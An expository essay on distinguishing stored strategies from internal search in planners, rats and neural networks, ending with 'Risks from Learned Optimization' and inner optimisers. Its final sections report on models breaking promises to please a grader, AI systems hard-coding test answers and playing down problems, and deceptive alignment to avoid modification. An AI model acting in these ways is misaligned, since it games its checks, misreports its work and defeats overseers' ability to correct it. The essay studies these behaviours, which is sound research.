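In 1978 the computer scientist Leonard Adleman published a proof that advice can replace randomness. Many fast programs use random coin tosses and occasionally give a wrong answer. Running such a program repeatedly and taking the most common answer can make errors as rare as one likes. Suppose that the chance of an error on any 100-bit input is below 1 in 2^101. There are 2^100 such inputs, so a random series of coin tosses fails, on average, for less than half an input. Each series fails for a whole number of inputs, so at least one series must fail for none. Somebody can write that series down as advice, and the program can then use it to answer every 100-bit input correctly. The proof shows that such a series exists but gives no method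 for finding it, so finding it might take a great deal of outer intelligence.

The situation is different for search problems, many of which are in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a machine can check quickly, as with the combination lock. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. In 1982 Richard Karp and Richard Lipton published a theorem that if P/poly contains all of NP, the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses. This hierarchy sorts questions by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for every". An NP question has the form "is there a solution?". A question one level higher might be "is there an opening move that works against every reply?", and further levels add more moves. If good advice existed for NP problems, questions from every level could be reduced to questions at the second.

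If advice is powerful enough, "there is" and "for every" can change places. For example, one could ask whether, for every lock in a huge family, there is a combination that opens it. If short advice let a fast machine open any lock that can be opened, one could instead ask whether there is advice with which the machine opens every lock in the family. Bad advice could not produce a false yes, because each combination can be checked quickly. Repeating the exchange would shorten longer chains of alternating "for every" and "there is", and the polynomial hierarchy, which is built from such chains, would collapse. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that it does not collapse. If they are right, no amount of preparation gives a small, fast machine the answers to all NP-hard problems.

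Jonsson and Bäckström applied this theorem to universal plans in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996). They thought neither Ginsberg nor Schoppers had settled their dispute rigorously enough. Their proof uses a planning task with *n* switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". The planner can set each switch only once. It can tick off a condition when any of its three parts is true, and the goal is to tick off the whole list. With ten switches there are at most 8,000 conditions, and no plan needs more than 8,020 steps. The task is hard because an early mistake is permanent, so a universal plan has to set even the first switch correctly.

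Deciding whether some setting of the switches satisfies all the conditions is NP-hard. A universal plan that was small, fast at each step and always reached the goal when possible would serve as advice for that problem, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Jonsson and Bäckström point out that no way of compressing the plan can avoid this, because the theorem covers every kind of advice.

A complete universal plan is easy to construct if it can be either enormous or slow. An enormous plan can be a decision tree that checks each fact in turn and has the right action at the end of every branch. A slow plan can be a small program that uses internal search to find a shortest plan from the present situation, takes only the first step, and repeats. It has to find a *shortest* plan because otherwise it might turn a switch on, form a new plan that begins by turning it off, and go on like that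 forever. For a hard enough problem, a designer probably has to either store the answers or let the machine compute them at length.

Even the blocks world contains hard problems of this kind. Jonsson and Bäckström cite a proof by Bart Selman that for some goals there, no small and fast universal plan produces the *fewest* possible moves, unless P/poly contains NP. Blockhead always builds the stack, but not always in the fewest moves, because it puts every obstructing block on the table even when moving one somewhere else would save a move later. Whether a task calls for search can therefore depend on how good the result has to be. Flint's controller has a vast amount of time and no need to be efficient, which favours a crude routine.

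These results do not rule out a stored strategy for Life. Clearing ash may not be NP-hard, and the theorems concern the worst inputs of each length, whereas Flint asks only for success in most random surroundings. The theorems also describe how the required size and time grow, not how much a patch of a particular size would need. They probably do rule out a small, fast strategy that solves every planning problem. The slow methods people use for NP-hard problems mostly try out possibilities, but the theorems limit a machine's size and speed without determining how it must use the extra time.

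A machine can also try possibilities in the world instead of comparing them internally, as the bacterium does when it moves at random. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) let universal plans use random numbers and relaxed the requirement for success to allow for chance. Such plans still cannot handle planning problems in general, but the researchers proved that, for a restricted class, small randomised plans can meet the relaxed requirement while choosing each action quickly. This holds even though deciding whether a problem in the class has a solution is as hard as it is for planning in general. They also tested a randomised planner against Graphplan, a conventional planner, on several kinds of problem. Neither was consistently faster, and no single feature of a problem reliably predicted how well the randomised planner would do.

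## Telling a stored strategy from a search in animals and trained networks

We can't tell how a particular rat or neural network works from how many situations a stored strategy can cover. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it expects food and wants it, or because practice has linked the lever to pressing so firmly that it presses whether or not it wants the food. Psychologists call the first *goal-directed* and the second a *habit*, which is a stored strategy much like Schoppers's cached plans. Rats of both kinds behave alike as long as the food stays good, so in the early 1980s experimenters began to tell them apart by making the food worthless.

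### When the food goes bad

Adams and Dickinson reported the first such experiment in 1981, and *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes its design. Rats pressed a lever to earn one food and also received a different food that did not depend on pressing. The experimenters then made each rat averse to one of the two foods, away from the lever. When the rats could press the lever again, it no longer delivered anything. Rats averse to the earned food pressed significantly less than rats averse to the free food. Both groups had become averse to a food, so a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference.

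The test works only if the lever delivers no food. If food had still arrived, a rat could have pressed, tasted it and given up, which takes just a feedback rule. Without food, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad.

In 1982 Adams let one group of rats earn food for 100 lever presses and another for 500, then gave both groups an aversion to the food. The 100-press group pressed less than rats without the aversion. The 500-press group pressed just as much as those rats, even though rats with this aversion refuse the food when offered it.

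Habit formation depends on more than the number of repetitions. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that rats free to press a lever throughout long sessions can form a habit after about 360 rewards. In another set-up, the lever worked only during a 30-second tone, and rats were still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewards. About half of those tones had ended without food. When Bouton's group arranged for every tone to bring food, while keeping the total number of rewards the same, a habit formed. Bouton suggests that rats stop paying attention to an action once its reward is fully predictable. This explanation does not cover every case, because when the cue was the lever sliding into the cage, habits formed whether or not food always followed.

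Having a choice also seems to keep behaviour goal-directed. Rats that practised two actions for two different foods stayed sensitive to the value of each food despite long training. Klossek and colleagues tested this in 42 children aged three and four, who touched butterfly icons on a screen to play clips from two cartoons. Half of the children saw both icons every time, and the other half saw one at a time. The researchers then showed clips from one cartoon repeatedly until it lost its appeal, and tested the children with icons that no longer played clips. Children who had been able to choose favoured the icon for the other cartoon. The rest showed no preference, though they had seen as many clips of each cartoon.

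Evidence that practice alone creates habits in adults is weaker. One experiment had found the effect, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reported five failures to induce habits and found no sign that extensive training made people less sensitive to a reward's value. One possible reason is that the researchers told people which rewards had become worthless, which may have made them think about their goals.

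Forming a habit does not erase what an animal knows. According to Bouton, unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings can make a habitual rat goal-directed again. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) found in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that the same rat can also pass the test for one action and fail it for another. Their thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. After the rats drank the sugar water, the experimenters made half of them ill with lithium chloride straight away and the rest six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the drink. The next day, compared with the other rats, those made ill straight away performed the second action less often, but not the first. In a further experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again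 after the illness also cut back on the first action.

A planner that simulated the whole chain of steps would have had no reason to start it once the drink was bad. These rats apparently had to taste the drink and learn its new value before that value affected the earlier step.

The devaluation test is better at detecting stored strategies than search. If a rat keeps working for food it would refuse to eat, it is clearly not choosing its actions by their results. But a rat that stops may only be predicting the result of one action and checking that result's current value, without considering other actions or comparing where they lead.

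### Chess without explicit search

Researchers can examine every number a neural network computes, and they can train one specifically to do without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to train such a network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took positions from 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program of the time, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Stockfish makes these estimates by searching through many possible continuations. It took 50 milliseconds for each of the 15.3 billion estimates, or about 8,864 days of computing in total. The researchers then trained a transformer, the type of network that language models use, to predict each estimate from just the position and the move.

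A short program uses the network to rate every legal move and plays the one with the highest rating. The largest version, with 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers), reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. The gap may be partly because people resign lost games while programs play on, and because programs may exploit mistakes more fully. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the version of Stockfish it was trained to imitate.

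Memorised answers cannot account for the network's performance on the puzzles, because only 1.33% of the positions had appeared in training. The network is also too small to store a plain table of its training answers. Each answer is one of 128 levels and takes seven bits, so the table would need about 107 billion bits, while the network's parameters hold fewer than 9 billion, even at 32 bits each.

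The phrase "without explicit search" needs some qualification, because the program around the network compares the scores of all the legal moves and picks the best. This already fits the 2019 definition of an optimiser, though the program looks only one move ahead. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to name a move directly, which removes the comparison. In a test with smaller networks, the move-naming networks solved 65.7% of puzzles and the move-rating networks solved 83.3%, but the researchers attribute much of the gap to the move-rating networks having more training data.

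The player sometimes failed to win completely won positions, as might be expected of a system without a plan. Several moves could tie for the top score, so it could begin one way of giving checkmate and switch to another on the next move. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose the move whenever it confirmed that the network's five best moves all had a winning chance above 99%. This means the player's chess rating reflects a small amount of real search, in games it had nearly won.

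Most of the search took place in the network's history, one of the places Garrabrant's conjecture allows. But searching during play still makes a large difference. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, the move-choosing network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, scored 2292 alone, while the full program scored 2858 when it searched before each move.

### What happens on the square h4

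The program around Ruoss's network does not look ahead, but the network might do so internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs of this in a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They ran the network without its usual search, so it took a position and gave a probability for each move after one pass through its layers. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, which let the researchers investigate one square at a time.

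In one of the chess puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network only has to output the knight move. If it finds that move by looking ahead, its internal representation of h4 should contain information about the rook's later move there.

To find out, the researchers made a small change to the position that altered the best move. They ran the network on both versions and copied the numbers for one square at one layer from the changed version into the original. If the network then gave the right move a much lower probability, that square had held information the network needed. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's answer but hardly affected a weaker network's, to avoid effects that simple pattern recognition would explain.

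In the tenth layer, replacing the numbers on the square of the player's *next* move had a large average effect, equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. Among squares with no such role, even the most important one in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. Two other results support the same interpretation:

- One part of the twelfth layer often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one. Setting a single number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
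- A *probe*, a simple program trained to read information from a network's internal numbers, identified the square of the later move 92% of the time. On an untrained copy of the network, such probes managed only 15%.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker network did not, so the puzzles were not typical chess positions. They do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

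Jenner and colleagues' result complicates that of Ruoss and colleagues because the two networks are similar in design and strength. The Leela network also learned by imitating a searching program, an earlier version of Leela. Jenner and colleagues therefore think that Ruoss's network may look ahead internally too. A network trained on the results of search could store many good judgements about positions, but it could also learn to do a small part of the searching itself.

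### Look-ahead, search and rules of thumb

Following one line of play is not yet search, and Jenner and colleagues say that they did not test whether Leela compares different lines. The boundary between looking ahead and applying stored rules is also blurred. "A rook on this square attacks everything along its row" is a rule of thumb, and applying it to a rook already on the board is ordinary pattern recognition. Some of the parts of Leela that follow rook moves seem to apply this rule to a square the rook has yet to reach. Looking ahead may consist of applying many such rules to positions that have not yet occurred.

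One could test whether a network compares options by adapting the test psychologists use on rats. This would involve lowering the leading option's score inside the network and checking whether the network then chooses the second-best option.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, came closer to addressing whether a network compares candidate moves. They broke the calculations of a newer Leela network into *features*, patterns of activity that each correspond to something recognisable, such as a threat of checkmate, and traced which features raised or lowered the probability of each move. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel and came together on the squares where each move starts and ends.

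In one position, White's queen could give checkmate immediately by capturing on h7. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Its calculation took into account the bishop that supports the queen and the rook that defends nearby, but gave too much weight to defensive considerations involving a pawn on g2. A program that tried every move and checked the result would have found the checkmate at once. So the network compares several candidate moves in parallel, but in this case the comparison looks more like combining many rules of thumb than like a search.

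Even when a network looks ahead, the result may not determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner's tests on puzzles that Leela "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead failed or worked normally but was overridden by something else. Its subtitle gives the conclusion that "learned priors override look-ahead". A network can therefore contain both a planning mechanism and a store of habits, as a rat can.

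### A network that plans its pushes

The clearest evidence of search inside a trained network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner may be stuck there. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on these puzzles by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever tends to earn reward. They did not build in a planner or a model of the game. The network has a grid of memory that matches the board, and it runs the same calculation several times before each move.

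The network behaved as if it planned. It could handle more boxes than it had trained on, and it solved 4.7% more puzzles when it could process the first view of the board ten times before moving. If Ginsberg is right that extra time cannot improve the choice made from a stored plan, this improvement counts against a stored plan. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), the benefit of extra time appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, then grew for hard puzzles and shrank for medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve the medium ones without the extra time.

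Such behaviour might still come from complicated rules of thumb, so Bush, Chung and colleagues looked inside a network of the same design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They would call it planning only if the network formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

They first trained probes to read from the network's memory the direction from which the player would next step onto each square, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network's memory held information about future moves that was not easy to read from the board. The probes' answers for all the squares together formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

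The researchers then watched several of these routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some puzzles, the network first formed an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one or assigned a box to a different target. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the routes became steadily better predictions of what it later did.

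Finally, they altered the plans. They designed puzzles with a short route, which the network would normally take, and a long one. They added the signal for "never" to the network's memory of squares on the short route, and the signal for the direction that led along the long route to its memory of squares at the start of that route. The player then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they changed, compared with about 30% when they added random signals of similar strength. Making the player push a *box* the long way was harder. It worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random signals.

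In the examples shown, the network followed the inserted arrow and also filled in the rest of the long route itself, as one would expect if the signals were parts of a plan. The alteration resembles the test with spoiled food because it marks one option as unavailable and the network switches to another.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how such a network forms its plans. Its memory consists of 96 layers of numbers called channels, each covering the whole board, and 59 of them hold parts of planned paths. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box or the player will move right from that square. The network constructs a path roughly as follows:

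1. It places short pieces of path next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. Each piece grows by a few squares at a time, straight ahead where possible and round a corner otherwise. The connections that do this encode where a move in each direction leads, so they form part of a world model.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop the growth.
4. If a path runs into trouble, the negative numbers spread back along it and erase it, which lets an alternative emerge.
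5. Where two paths compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

The researchers checked these claims by interfering with the network. Erasing the information that the 59 path channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. When they cut the connections through which two equally good paths suppress each other, both paths stayed active. They also strengthened the connections that extend paths, which let the network solve a board of 40 by 40 squares. It had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, so it could not have stored an answer for one that large.

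Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser. It generates alternatives, discards those that fail and chooses between the rest, but it is less clear that it has the "explicitly represented" objective that the 2019 definition requires. The network records where the targets are, but nothing in the path channels measures how long a path is, even though each step slightly reduced the reward in training. The network usually takes the shorter of two paths because the shorter one connects box and target sooner. The researchers used this to make it take a longer path.

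This is a weak reason to deny that it searches. *Breadth-first search*, a standard method in computer science, finds shortest paths in much the same way. It explores everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and stops at the first route that reaches the goal, without comparing route lengths. If breadth-first search counts as search, so should a similar procedure produced by training.

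The finding may not extend far beyond this case, because Sokoban rewards planning unusually strongly and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

### Choosing the rhyme before the line

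Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme before it starts writing the line. A language model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time, so it could in principle pick the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the new line ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green".

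So the chosen word shaped the words before it, which is planning in an ordinary sense. Two candidates were also present at once, but both could have come from stored knowledge of what rhymes with "grab it". The experiment does not show that the model worked out a line for each and compared them.

Other models may not plan their rhymes in this way. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looks for where several families of models store planning information. In every size of Qwen3 up to 32 billion parameters, and of Llama-3 up to 70 billion, the line break held information consistent with a plan, but the models relied on the last word of the previous line throughout. Someone who only probed the line break might have concluded that these models planned there, even though the information had little effect on what they wrote.

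When language models do anticipate later text, they may do so only a short way ahead. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) tested Llama and Qwen models as they generated random samples. The models' internal activations predicted the next few tokens to some extent, but predicted tokens further ahead much less well. The predictions improved as the output accumulated, until they accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in later tokens for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. The increase could reflect firmer plans, but text that follows an established pattern is also easier to predict.

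When testing for search, the options that a model does *not* choose matter most. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, who found that models keep information about correct continuations they never use. It gives three possible explanations for this, which could apply together. A model answering a question about a railway might hold information about two routes because it has learned the map. It might have worked out where each route leads while answering. Or the probe used to detect this information might have learned to work out the second route from other information in the model. Only the second explanation involves anything like search, and even then the model would have to compare the routes and use the comparison to choose.

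### Trying and rejecting in writing

Reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long series of steps before answering, search more visibly. Asked for two whole numbers that add up to 20 and multiply to 91, such a model might write 10 × 10 = 100, which is too high, then 9 × 11 = 99 and 8 × 12 = 96, and finally 7 × 13 = 91, which works. The question contains the objective, and the model's text contains the options, the score for each and the choice.

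A reasoning model like this fits the 2019 definition of an optimiser if one counts the text as part of the running system. Each new token depends on everything written so far, so the text serves as a memory for options the model has tried. Leela's network has to choose a move within 15 layers, but a reasoning model goes through its layers again for every token, so it can keep trying candidates for as long as it has room to write.

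None of this requires search within a single pass. The model could produce each line with a stored rule, such as "if the product is too high, move the numbers further apart", and the process as a whole would still generate and test candidates. As with a chess program, only the procedure is fixed in advance.

Training can produce that procedure without anyone writing it by hand. Bush and colleagues compare the way the Sokoban network drops a route that will not work to the behaviour of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which sometimes stops to correct its own reasoning in what its developers called "aha moments". Anyone can read DeepSeek-R1's revisions, but researchers needed probes to find the Sokoban network's.

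Even readable steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. A model might already have the answer and write a plausible search to go with it, or do part of the work inside its layers and leave that part out of the text. One way to check is to alter the text, as Bush and colleagues altered plans. Suppose somebody changes the last line of the example to "7 times 13 is 81, which is too low" and lets the model continue. If it looks for another pair, the written check was guiding it. If it answers "7 and 13" without comment, the answer came from somewhere other than the written search.

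## What this means for optimisers arising inside trained systems

Training gradually adjusts a neural network's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, to improve its score. The weights normally stay fixed after training, and the network runs from them much as a Life pattern runs from its initial configuration. Training therefore does the job of Flint's designer. It searches beforehand, without access to the situations the network will meet later, and leaves the result in the weights. That result may be a stored strategy, a feedback rule, an inner optimiser or some mixture.

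The designer of a Game of Life pattern knows whether it searches internally or follows responses fixed in its initial configuration. Developers who train a network can see how well it scores, but they can't tell from the score which of the two it does. Scott Garrabrant, whose conjecture allows the search to lie in a system's history, also co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), which considers when such a search is likely to produce another one inside the system.

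### Dividing the work between training and running

*Risks from Learned Optimization* measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of strategies still under consideration. It hypothesises that any given level of performance requires a minimum number of bits. Training can supply them by tuning the system's responses, or the trained system can supply them by choosing among actions while it runs.

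In their toy model, an environment comes in *N* kinds, each of which needs a completely different strategy, and training has *P* bits to spend. Producing a system that can do *x* bits of optimisation for itself costs *f*(*x*) bits. Training spends the rest on tuned responses, and it settles on the *x* that gives each kind of environment the most optimisation in total:

```
x* = the value of x that maximises  (P − f(x)) / N + x,   with f(x) ≤ P
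```

The tuning appears divided by *N* because a response tuned for one kind of environment is no use in another. The system can direct all of its own search at whatever situation it is in, so that search appears undivided.

Hubinger and colleagues did not specify *f*. Suppose that training has 10,000 bits and that each bit of search at run time costs 100 of them. The two extreme ways of spending the budget then give each kind of environment the following:

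| Kinds of environment | Everything spent on tuning | Everything spent on an inner optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 bits | 100 bits |
| 100 | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 100 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 bits | 100 bits |

Tuned responses do much better than an inner optimiser when there are few kinds of environment, but worse when there are many. If there are *N* kinds, one more bit of search is worth having if it takes fewer than *N* bits of training. If the system also needs 5,000 bits of training before it can search at all, the remaining training provides only 50 bits of search, and the break-even point moves from 100 kinds of environment to 200. Some such initial requirement is likely, because training improves a network in small steps and half a search algorithm may be no better than none. Hubinger and colleagues called this the problem of *reachability*.

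*N*, which itaibn0's argument also depends on, counts the situations that need *different* strategies. There may be far fewer of these than there are situations that can occur. If a machine in Flint's grid needed a separate response for every typical 25-by-25 patch of ash, *N* would be about 2^117, and search would do better almost regardless of the resources it required. If the machine could treat every block alike and every blinker alike, *N* might be a few dozen, and stored responses would do better under the figures in the example. Hubinger and colleagues admitted in a footnote that their definition of *N* is somewhat vague, since one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. The formula explains why variety matters, but it doesn't measure how much variety a task has.

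The formula also leaves out a third way to use the budget, a short general rule like the ones for adding numbers or copying a stack of blocks. As with a search, the share of the budget used on such a rule is not divided by *N*. A large *N* is therefore a good reason to expect something other than separately tuned responses, but a weaker reason to expect search.

Hubinger and colleagues considered it plausible that a network could play chess well only by learning something like a tree search, because positions in games like chess branch so much. Researchers have since examined chess networks and found partial support for this. The networks look ahead, but they seem to weigh moves largely by rules of thumb.

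### Short descriptions and time to think

An inner optimiser can also take up less space than a list of the actions it would choose. Hubinger and colleagues imagined training a system on a single maze, so long and complicated that a general maze-solving program might be much shorter than a list of every turn. If training favoured short programs strongly enough, it could produce an inner optimiser even with only one maze to solve.

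The example works less well if shorter rules are available. "Keep a wall on your right" is shorter than most route planners and gets through many mazes. Pressure for brevity favours search only where no simpler rule does well enough. It is also uncertain how strong this pressure is in practice. Evolution has to specify a brain through a much smaller amount of DNA, whereas training sets every weight in a network directly. Neural networks do still tend to fit simple functions to their data. A model without this tendency, which learns each answer separately as a table does, can never become an inner optimiser.

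Search also takes time, so training that penalises slow answers should favour responses worked out beforehand. Hubinger and colleagues offered a "speculative conjecture" that neither the smallest nor the shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem can be an inner optimiser. Memory favours search, because a system that can save intermediate results can spread a long calculation over many steps. The Sokoban network has such a memory, and reasoning models use their own written text as one. In 2019 developers used vastly more computation to train most models than to run them, which Hubinger and colleagues took as a reason to expect networks of finely tuned heuristics. A reasoning model that writes thousands of words before answering does much more of its computation at run time.

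*Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests a few ways to make inner optimisers less likely. Developers could train many narrow systems instead of one general system, or avoid tasks that involve predicting people, since a system that can reason about human planning might reuse the same machinery to plan for itself. They could also build in a search by hand, so that the network has less need to learn one. Leela Chess Zero shows that this may not be enough, because its network learned some look-ahead even though the full program searches before every move.

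### Varied training and seeking reward

A model could do well in nearly any training environment by working out what the *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, will reward, and then doing that. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, treats the spread of such strategies as something to measure. It introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

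An earlier toy model in the essay *Physics of RL* illustrates this reasoning. The system being trained can approach each task either by thinking about what earns reward or by using a skill specific to that task, and with enough practice either approach can reach a perfect score. The approach that scores better becomes more common and so gets more practice. Some of what the system learns in one environment carries over to others.

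In a single environment, thinking about reward becomes dominant only if it starts out more effective than the skills specific to that environment or improves much faster. Each added environment gives the system more practice at thinking about reward, which also helps in other environments. If thinking about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do, it can become dominant with enough variety, even if it was very rare at the start. A model at the opposite extreme memorises a table of good actions for every training environment.

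This is close to the 2019 argument, with reward-seeking in place of search, and it has a similar gap. Varied environments favour general strategies, but reward-seeking is only one of them. One commenter observed that arithmetic also generalises well across environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, some related motivations would also score as well in training as reward-seeking.

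Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a real model seeks reward by changing what it believed about its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They further trained two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

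The models were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run of reinforcement learning without safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed coding-style preferences over those of other authorities, though the strength of the trend varied.

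These results follow one training run over time, so they concern *more* training and do not test the prediction about more *varied* training. The trend may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and not finding the effect. This was a course project, and Olmo differs from o3 in many ways, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce the effect.

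Højmark and colleagues changed a belief outside the task and then tested whether behaviour changed with it, as in the spoiled-food experiment. Their experiment therefore has the same limit. A model that passes must be using what it believes about the grader, but it could do so by following a fixed rule, "do whatever the grader rewards", without comparing actions. The o3 results are evidence for something like the explicit objective in the 2019 definition, but not for the search. The Sokoban network provides strong evidence of search but only weak evidence of an objective.

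The work on training dynamics does not settle the question either, because a trait can spread regardless of the mechanism that produces it. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that planning ahead and treating the reward process as something to manipulate are separate properties. A system might tamper with its reward slightly by accident, score higher, and so tamper more often until it did so reliably, without ever needing to foresee the result.

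### Wrong goals without a search

A trained system can competently pursue the wrong goal without searching, so the absence of search is not in itself reassuring. Langosco et al. (2022) and Shah et al. (2022) described *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. In one example, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so both goals led to the same place. A feedback rule that kept moving right and jumped over obstacles could make this mistake as easily as a planner.

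The mistake is possible because training rewards only a system's behaviour, whatever goal produced it. Hubinger and colleagues gave the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors that are all red during training. If it later meets blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may go to either, and nobody can tell from its training record which it will choose.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how such goals form. They trained small networks to walk through mazes to an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again with another object. They then placed each of 108 networks in mazes with two objects, trying 276 pairings, and recorded which object it reached first. The networks' preferences were mostly consistent, even though they had trained with only one object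 at a time. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each network, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairings they had held back.

Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second. A simplified version of the model that Brown and Young fitted to their results shows how this can happen. Suppose that a network values an object by adding a value for its colour to a value for its shape, and that training raises both equally until the goal is worth 4:

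| | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on red crosses | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After further training on black crosses | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A black cross is now worth 4, as the latest training required, but a red cross is worth 5. The network would perform well throughout its second stage of training but still go to the old goal whenever both objects were present. In the real networks, shape generally counted for more than colour. The full model predicted the networks' preferences fairly well from their training histories alone, even when Brown and Young fitted it only to networks trained in one stage and used it to predict the preferences of those trained in two. Brown and Young used one type of network in one type of maze, and trained each network only once.

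Brown and Young measured behaviour and did not examine whether the networks search internally. Adding up values for colour and shape requires no planning, but finding a way to an object through an unfamiliar maze might. If these networks turned out not to search, that would be evidence against the assumption that coherent goals are a sign of search. Hubinger and colleagues had already described that assumption as uncertain.

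Larger systems also pursue unintended goals. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current AI systems that routinely hard-code the answers to test cases, train on the test set and play down problems to score well. Redwood considers this behaviour still somewhat incoherent. A program with hard-coded answers is a small lookup table, even if the model that wrote it reasoned at length about how to pass the tests.

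### Whether search makes a wrong goal more dangerous

Hubinger and colleagues singled out search because an inner optimiser works out each action from its own objective, so it should go on pursuing that objective when circumstances change. If the objective is wrong, the system may take extreme actions that nobody anticipated, and training can correct it only after it has acted. A stored response reflects the situations that training covered, and elsewhere it may simply stop working, like the wall-following robot beside a free-standing block.

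"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives two examples of cleaning robots. One wants as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. During training the floor is the easiest source of dust, so the robot cleans well. Later it finds that the soil in a potted plant is a better source. The other wants as little stuff as possible to exist and wrongly believes that the dirt it collects is destroyed. It also cleans well until it learns otherwise and changes its behaviour. A robot with a stored sweeping routine would not make either discovery. As a system that searches becomes more competent, its behaviour can reveal a flaw in its goal that its ignorance had hidden.

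The most serious case they described is *deceptive alignment*, in which a capable inner optimiser behaves as though it shared the training objective while pursuing another. Højmark and colleagues similarly allow that a model might please its grader to avoid modification or gain influence later. It is hard to see how a system could *devise* such a plan without predicting the results of different actions. But a system could carry out a stored harmful plan without making such predictions, like Flint's computer that waits 24 hours and then exploits a security flaw.

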